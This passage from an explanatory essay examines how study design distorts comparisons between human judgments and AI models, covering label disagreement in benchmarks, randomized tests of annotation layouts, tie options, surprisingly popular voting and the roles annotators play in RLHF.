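If there is strong separate evidence that a model recognizes objects as people do, but it matches people poorly on one task, a researcher can reasonably look for a fault in the task. The researcher still has to find that fault without using the model, for example by showing that people misunderstood the instructions. Rejecting a task because it makes the model look too human, or not human enough, would be circular.

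Researchers can compare tasks by their reliability, by how well the tasks predict people's later behavior, or by testing them on new participants, since none of these involves the model. They should also choose the task before scoring any models, or report every task they tried.

The same problem can arise when researchers use human labels to check an AI judge. Mei and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. They found that the share using both people and AI judges to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. If researchers revise the annotators' guidelines until people agree with the AI judge, that agreement doesn't show that the judge is accurate. Choosing hidden test questions with a reward model creates a milder version of this risk.

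### What audits of published baselines found

Wei and colleagues reviewed research on measurement and AI evaluation, used it to write a checklist, and applied the checklist to 115 human baselines for general-purpose AI models. They concluded that most comparisons between people and AI were not very trustworthy. Many included too few people, and in others, people and AI in effect did different tasks. Researchers can't detect such a mismatch from statistics on the human answers alone, because those answers may be reliable and valid for the task that people did.

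Better reporting would make a mismatch easier to find. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications, the testing conditions, the resources they could use and any differences from the AI's test. Mei and colleagues' audit suggests that papers often omit such details. The median paper reported only 7 of the 20 items on the audit's list, although the auditors gave credit for any information at all.

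Some benchmarks' "correct" answers may not be the ones people give. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Lance Ying and colleagues tested 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on 117 online participants, covering subjects such as irony, moral judgment and what other people believe. In 2,685 trials, participants' answers matched the benchmark's label an average of 69.7% of the time across the nine tasks.

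| Benchmark task | Answers that matched the label |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| What people believe and do (BigToM) | 82% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humor | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 53% |
| Supportive or unsupportive language | 45% |

A model that always gave the "correct" answer would therefore disagree with people on about three answers in ten. If 73% of people choose the label's answer on each question, the label always matches the majority and the remaining disagreement is between people, so this rate doesn't mean that 30% of the labels are wrong.

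Some labels seem wrong, at least as a record of what people think. One benchmark labels the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69.4 on a scale from 0 (unsupportive) to 100 (supportive).

The new response format may have added to the disagreement. Participants used sliders, and the researchers converted the slider positions into the benchmarks' fixed answers. On the task about supportive language, 66 counted as neutral and 67 as supportive, so a tiny movement could turn a match into a mismatch. Ying and colleagues also describe the 45% on this task as below chance, which they put at 50%. But the task had three possible answers, so someone guessing evenly among them would be right a third of the time.

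The number of answers per question also varied, from about 22 for dark humor to four for ambiguous stories. Four answers can suggest that a label is doubtful, but they are too few to show how opinion is divided in a population.

Participants also rated their confidence, which helps to separate people who are unsure from people who disagree. On some questions about irony and fantasy, participants confidently chose opposite ends of the scale. A majority vote would hide that split, and repeating the question would probably produce it again. Ying and colleagues note that people may differ because the material is ambiguous or because they understood the question differently. If they understood the question differently, a benchmark that rewards a model for reproducing the split rewards it for matching people's confusion about the task.

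## Study designs that reduce or expose the distortion

A researcher who suspects that a task steers people's answers can write two or more versions of it and randomly assign each participant to one. The groups then differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the versions. Without random assignment, the difference might come from the people, as in Zhang's data, where the people who searched the photographs were not the people who memorized them.

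### Measuring the effect of the task

The hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues, which used five screen layouts, shows what a randomized study can report. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, calculated that the share of tweets labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across the layouts. If the only uncertainty came from the choice of 3,000 tweets, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 points. Together they give

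√(3.3² + 0.9²) = 3.4 points

The 95% margin of error therefore grows from about ±1.8 points to ±6.7 points. A study with one layout would report the smaller margin. The larger one is approximate, because five layouts are a small sample of those a researcher might have chosen.

Researchers can split a fixed number of participants among several versions of a study and lose little precision in the average across versions. They can also check whether the models keep the same ranking in each version. With two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of the overall average, so measuring the method effect with equal precision takes four times as many participants.

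Random assignment can't detect a method effect that all the versions share, such as one caused by the definitions that all of Kern and colleagues' annotators read. It also doesn't show which version is best, because that requires a standard to compare the versions with.

### Testing the display before collecting the data

In *RClicks*, Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) studied where people click when using software that outlines the object they select in a photograph. They had to tell participants which object to select, but showing its shape might influence the click. They treated a text description as the unbiased reference and compared four visual displays with it on 100 photographs.

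Participants saw the whole photograph for 1.5 seconds, then the description or display, then the photograph again for 1.5 seconds before clicking once.

| How participants saw the target | Photographs where clicks did not differ significantly from the text version |
|---|---|
| Object alone on gray, in its original position | 58% |
| Object alone on gray, then moved to the corner | 56% |
| Black-and-white silhouette | 41% |
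| Whole photograph with the object outlined in green | 37% |

The silhouette led people to click on the object's geometric center. Antonov and colleagues chose the first display and call it unbiased, but the table shows only that it was the least biased of the four. If a display had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would find a difference on about 5% of photographs, but it found one on 42%. Different people saw each display, and the researchers don't say whether they assigned people at random.

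The comparison cost about $100 for 47,725 valid clicks, at 2 cents for every ten. The whole project collected 475,544 clicks and cost around $1,300. But workers earned only about $1.50 an hour, so a study with better pay would cost several times more.

Earlier benchmarks for models that outline objects based on user clicks assumed that people click in the center of the largest area the model has got wrong. When Antonov and colleagues instead simulated clicks from their human data, the models needed 5% to 29% more clicks to outline objects accurately.

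This design fails when there is no usable reference. Text can be ambiguous if a photograph contains several similar objects, and it is a poor way to point out a small area that a model has outlined wrongly. The researchers therefore assumed that the best display for the first click was also best for later corrections, which made up 61% of their clicks.

### Giving people and models comparable help

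Even a well-tested human task can produce a misleading comparison if people get more help than the model. Researchers can match the conditions by listing the instructions, examples, practice and feedback that people receive and giving the model an equivalent of each.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case where testing models under conditions closer to people's reversed the result. An earlier study had found that people did better than language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2023, Lampinen gave models a few examples first, and they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper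 nesting than people had faced.

Researchers can also match conditions by giving people less help. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), each participant answered a single test question without practice. Models did worse than people in this comparison but largely matched them when given examples. This design is expensive because each person provides only one answer, and the paper calls the condition "perhaps even contrived", since people usually get some practice.

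Giving humans and models identical instructions doesn't guarantee that a task is equally difficult for both. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf cite research in which the second method often gave better results, because the model didn't also have to make an explicit judgment about grammar. They recommend matching these extra demands for humans and models, as well as the wording.

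Deciding which demands are extra is difficult. When language models did worse on letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models of the time did badly without a programming tool. Researchers could excuse any failure by calling the failed step extra. They can make a more convincing case by changing only that step, for example by giving the model a counting tool, and checking whether its score improves.

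The same change in format can also affect people and models differently. Reiter and colleagues had seven language models label the tweets from the hate-speech experiment. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. Giving people and models the same format would therefore not have canceled out its effect.

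Models' answers about their own values also depend on the format. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. They then had the models choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the value rankings from the two tests.

When LLaMA-3.1-405B was forced to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, its rankings from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a meaningful ranking.

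The highest correlation came from using different formats for the two tasks. Mahajan and colleagues plausibly argue that the neutral option removed weak preferences from the first ranking. But the higher correlation can't by itself justify that format, for the same reason that a close match with a model can't justify a human task.

### Letting people say they have no preference

Researchers can collect ratings as well as choices, or let people report indifference and doubt. A "no preference" option separates groups that look identical when everyone has to choose. In this invented example, 100 people compare two responses, and those with no preference choose at random if forced to choose.

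| Group | Prefer A | Prefer B | No preference | Forced choices for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 and 40 |
| Mostly indifferent | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 and 40 |

In the first group, choosing A disappoints 40 people. In the second, it disappoints nobody.

Buyl and colleagues note that human preference datasets seldom let people choose a tie, because a tie seems to provide no useful information about the two responses. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that ties made up 11.4% of votes for the typical pair of models in Chatbot Arena and, as one would expect, more (21.1%) when the models were close. Counting the ties didn't make small differences between models easier to detect.

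*Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on a language model, describes a similar result. Annotators used a five-point scale that let them choose "tie" or say that one response was slightly or much better. The scale didn't change the ranking of models, but it made annotators more confident in their answers. The main benefit of a tie option is therefore that it records what people think more clearly.

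A "tie" option fails when annotators use it to avoid reading the responses. A single "tie" button also groups together people who think both responses are good, people who think both are bad and people who can't tell, so separate buttons are better.

### Accepting more than one reasonable answer

People may also find two answers reasonable. Suppose they judge whether 100 comments are toxic, and 30 are unclear in this way. When they have to choose, they call all 30 acceptable. One AI judge also rates those 30 as unclear and matches people on the other 70, but it labels the unclear ones toxic when it has to choose, so it agrees with people 70% of the time. Another labels the unclear ones acceptable but gets 15 of the clear ones wrong, so it scores higher, at 85%, even though it is the worse judge.

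Asking people to select every reasonable answer would reverse this result, because the first judge's answers would be acceptable on all 100 comments and the second's on 85. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

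That figure is less certain than one from a direct test would be. Guerdan and colleagues assume that the available human data contain only forced choices, so they have to estimate which other answers people would have accepted. Asking people to select every answer they accept takes more of their time, and it produces little information if they select everything.

### Confidence, full distributions and context

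Asking people how confident they are can help separate firm opinions from guesses, as the repeated chatbot judgments suggested. But a confident answer can still be wrong, and asking about confidence may change the answer people give.

Asking seven language models for confidence scores changed their labels in an experiment by Reiter and colleagues. The share of tweets labeled offensive rose by 2.3 points, and the share labeled hate speech fell by 1.0. The scores also depended on the format, dropping by an average of 6.6 points for offensive language when models saw six tweets at a time. The experiment didn't test whether people react the same way. Researchers could find out by asking a random half of their participants for confidence scores and comparing the two halves' labels.

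Reporting the full distribution of answers shows the disagreement that a majority vote hides, but it requires many more people per item. If 70% of a population would choose answer A, an estimate of that percentage has a standard error of 26 points with three people, 9 points with 25, and 5 points with 100.

The extra expense is easier to justify when people differ for stable reasons. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical test of whether labels look more like imperfect attempts at one correct answer or like several people's own consistent answers. A single label suits the first case, and a distribution suits the second. However, a distribution also includes careless answers, so a model that matches it perfectly may have learned to reproduce annotators' random picks.

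Some disagreement disappears if annotators know who is asking and why. A nurse checking a dose and a worried parent may need different answers to "How much of this medicine is safe?" To test this, researchers can show some annotators the question alone and others the same question with a sentence about the user. If agreement rises and the preferred response changes from one user to another, the annotators who saw only the question disagreed partly because they didn't know who was asking.

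The similarity experiment provides indirect evidence, because models predicted people's choices better once they received the image people had used as context. A drawback in preference studies is that each label applies only to the user described. If the invented users are unlike the real ones, the more consistent labels will predict less accurately how people would judge the model in use.

### Asking people to predict others' answers

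More context won't help if most people are simply wrong. The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to identify the correct answer even when a majority gets it wrong. Researchers ask people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then pick the answer that is more common than predicted.

Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but suppose 60% of people say yes. They see little reason for doubt, so they predict that 90% will agree. The 40% who know better also know that the mistake is common, and predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction is

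0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% | −18 points |
| No | 40% | 22% | +18 points |

"No" is surprisingly popular, so the method selects it.

Rankings are harder because four items can appear in 24 orders, and few people could predict what percentage of people would choose each one. Hosseini and colleagues instead asked for a predicted ranking or top choice, and applied the method to two items at a time. In their experiment, 720 online workers ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. Combining votes with predictions worked better than votes alone, even when neither votes nor predictions alone were better than guessing.

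*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) reports a second experiment, in which 432 people judged five items at a time. The researchers combined these judgments into a ranking of 36 items, and the results were again better than with votes alone.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) released 12,384 responses from 1,152 people in *SP-Rank*. The participant numbers match those of the two earlier experiments combined, so the dataset appears to be a fuller account of them and not a new replication. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings correlated with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For votes alone, it gives the result for the most accurate of the three standard rules tested.

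| Items shown | People's own answer | Their prediction | Votes only | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Top choice | Top choice | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Top two | Top two | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Top three | Full ranking | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 | Full ranking | Top choice | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 5 | Top choice | Top choice | 0.40 | 0.38 |

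Under this rule, predictions made the result slightly worse when people gave only their top choice and predicted only others' top choice, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. The two largest gains came when people predicted a full ranking, but picking a top two and predicting others' top two worked almost as well. The main drawback is that predicting adds a second and often harder question to every item.

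The method requires a correct answer and a minority who know it and anticipate other people's mistake. It could help annotators judge whether a chatbot's factual claim is true, but it is a bad way to decide which of two poems people prefer. If 60% prefer poem A but everyone expected 80% to, the method picks poem B because it is more popular than expected, even though most people prefer A. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models, but they also list the assumption of a single true ranking as a limitation. The 2021 experiment also used questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give predictions, which isn't possible for matters of taste.

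### Deciding what annotators are for

Whether a minority should be able to overrule a majority depends on why researchers consult annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority as representatives of the public to decide how the system should behave. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

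| Role | Who should answer | A suitable question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | Usually a single label |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between annotators | Usually a single label |
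| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't require agreement with the designers or one another | Keep the full distribution |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't require agreement with the designers or one another | Use a rule that can be defended as fair |

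The participants' role determines which of the other designs make sense. Surprisingly popular voting suits studies that treat people's answers as evidence about facts. Hidden test questions with the designers' answers suit annotators who apply the designers' judgment to new cases, but they would remove dissenters from a group meant to represent the public. Where disagreement is legitimate, researchers can still test reliability by checking whether a second sample from the same population gives a similar distribution of answers.

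Coyne argues that real projects give annotators incompatible roles. In its 2022 study, OpenAI said labelers were following the researchers' preferences, and it favored applicants who agreed with the researchers. Yet it asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, a skill that would matter more if labelers were providing independent evidence. The instruction to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" didn't specify whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

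Mixed roles can also obscure who is responsible. If a company selects annotators because they agree with it and then says the public chose the model's behavior, it is presenting its own decisions as the public's.

Coyne's argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how much the suggested wordings change people's answers. A study could measure this by randomly assigning people to judge by company policy, by what most people would find offensive, or by what the system should be allowed to do. If all three groups gave the same labels, the choice of role would matter less for the data, though it would still matter for who may overrule the labels.

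Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing the annotators' role for each. For example, experts might judge medical accuracy while a representative sample judges offensiveness. This requires several groups of annotators, and someone still has to decide how to weigh the two qualities when the more accurate response is also more offensive. If the designers make that decision, the model's overall behavior partly extends their judgment, even if a representative sample supplied some of the labels.
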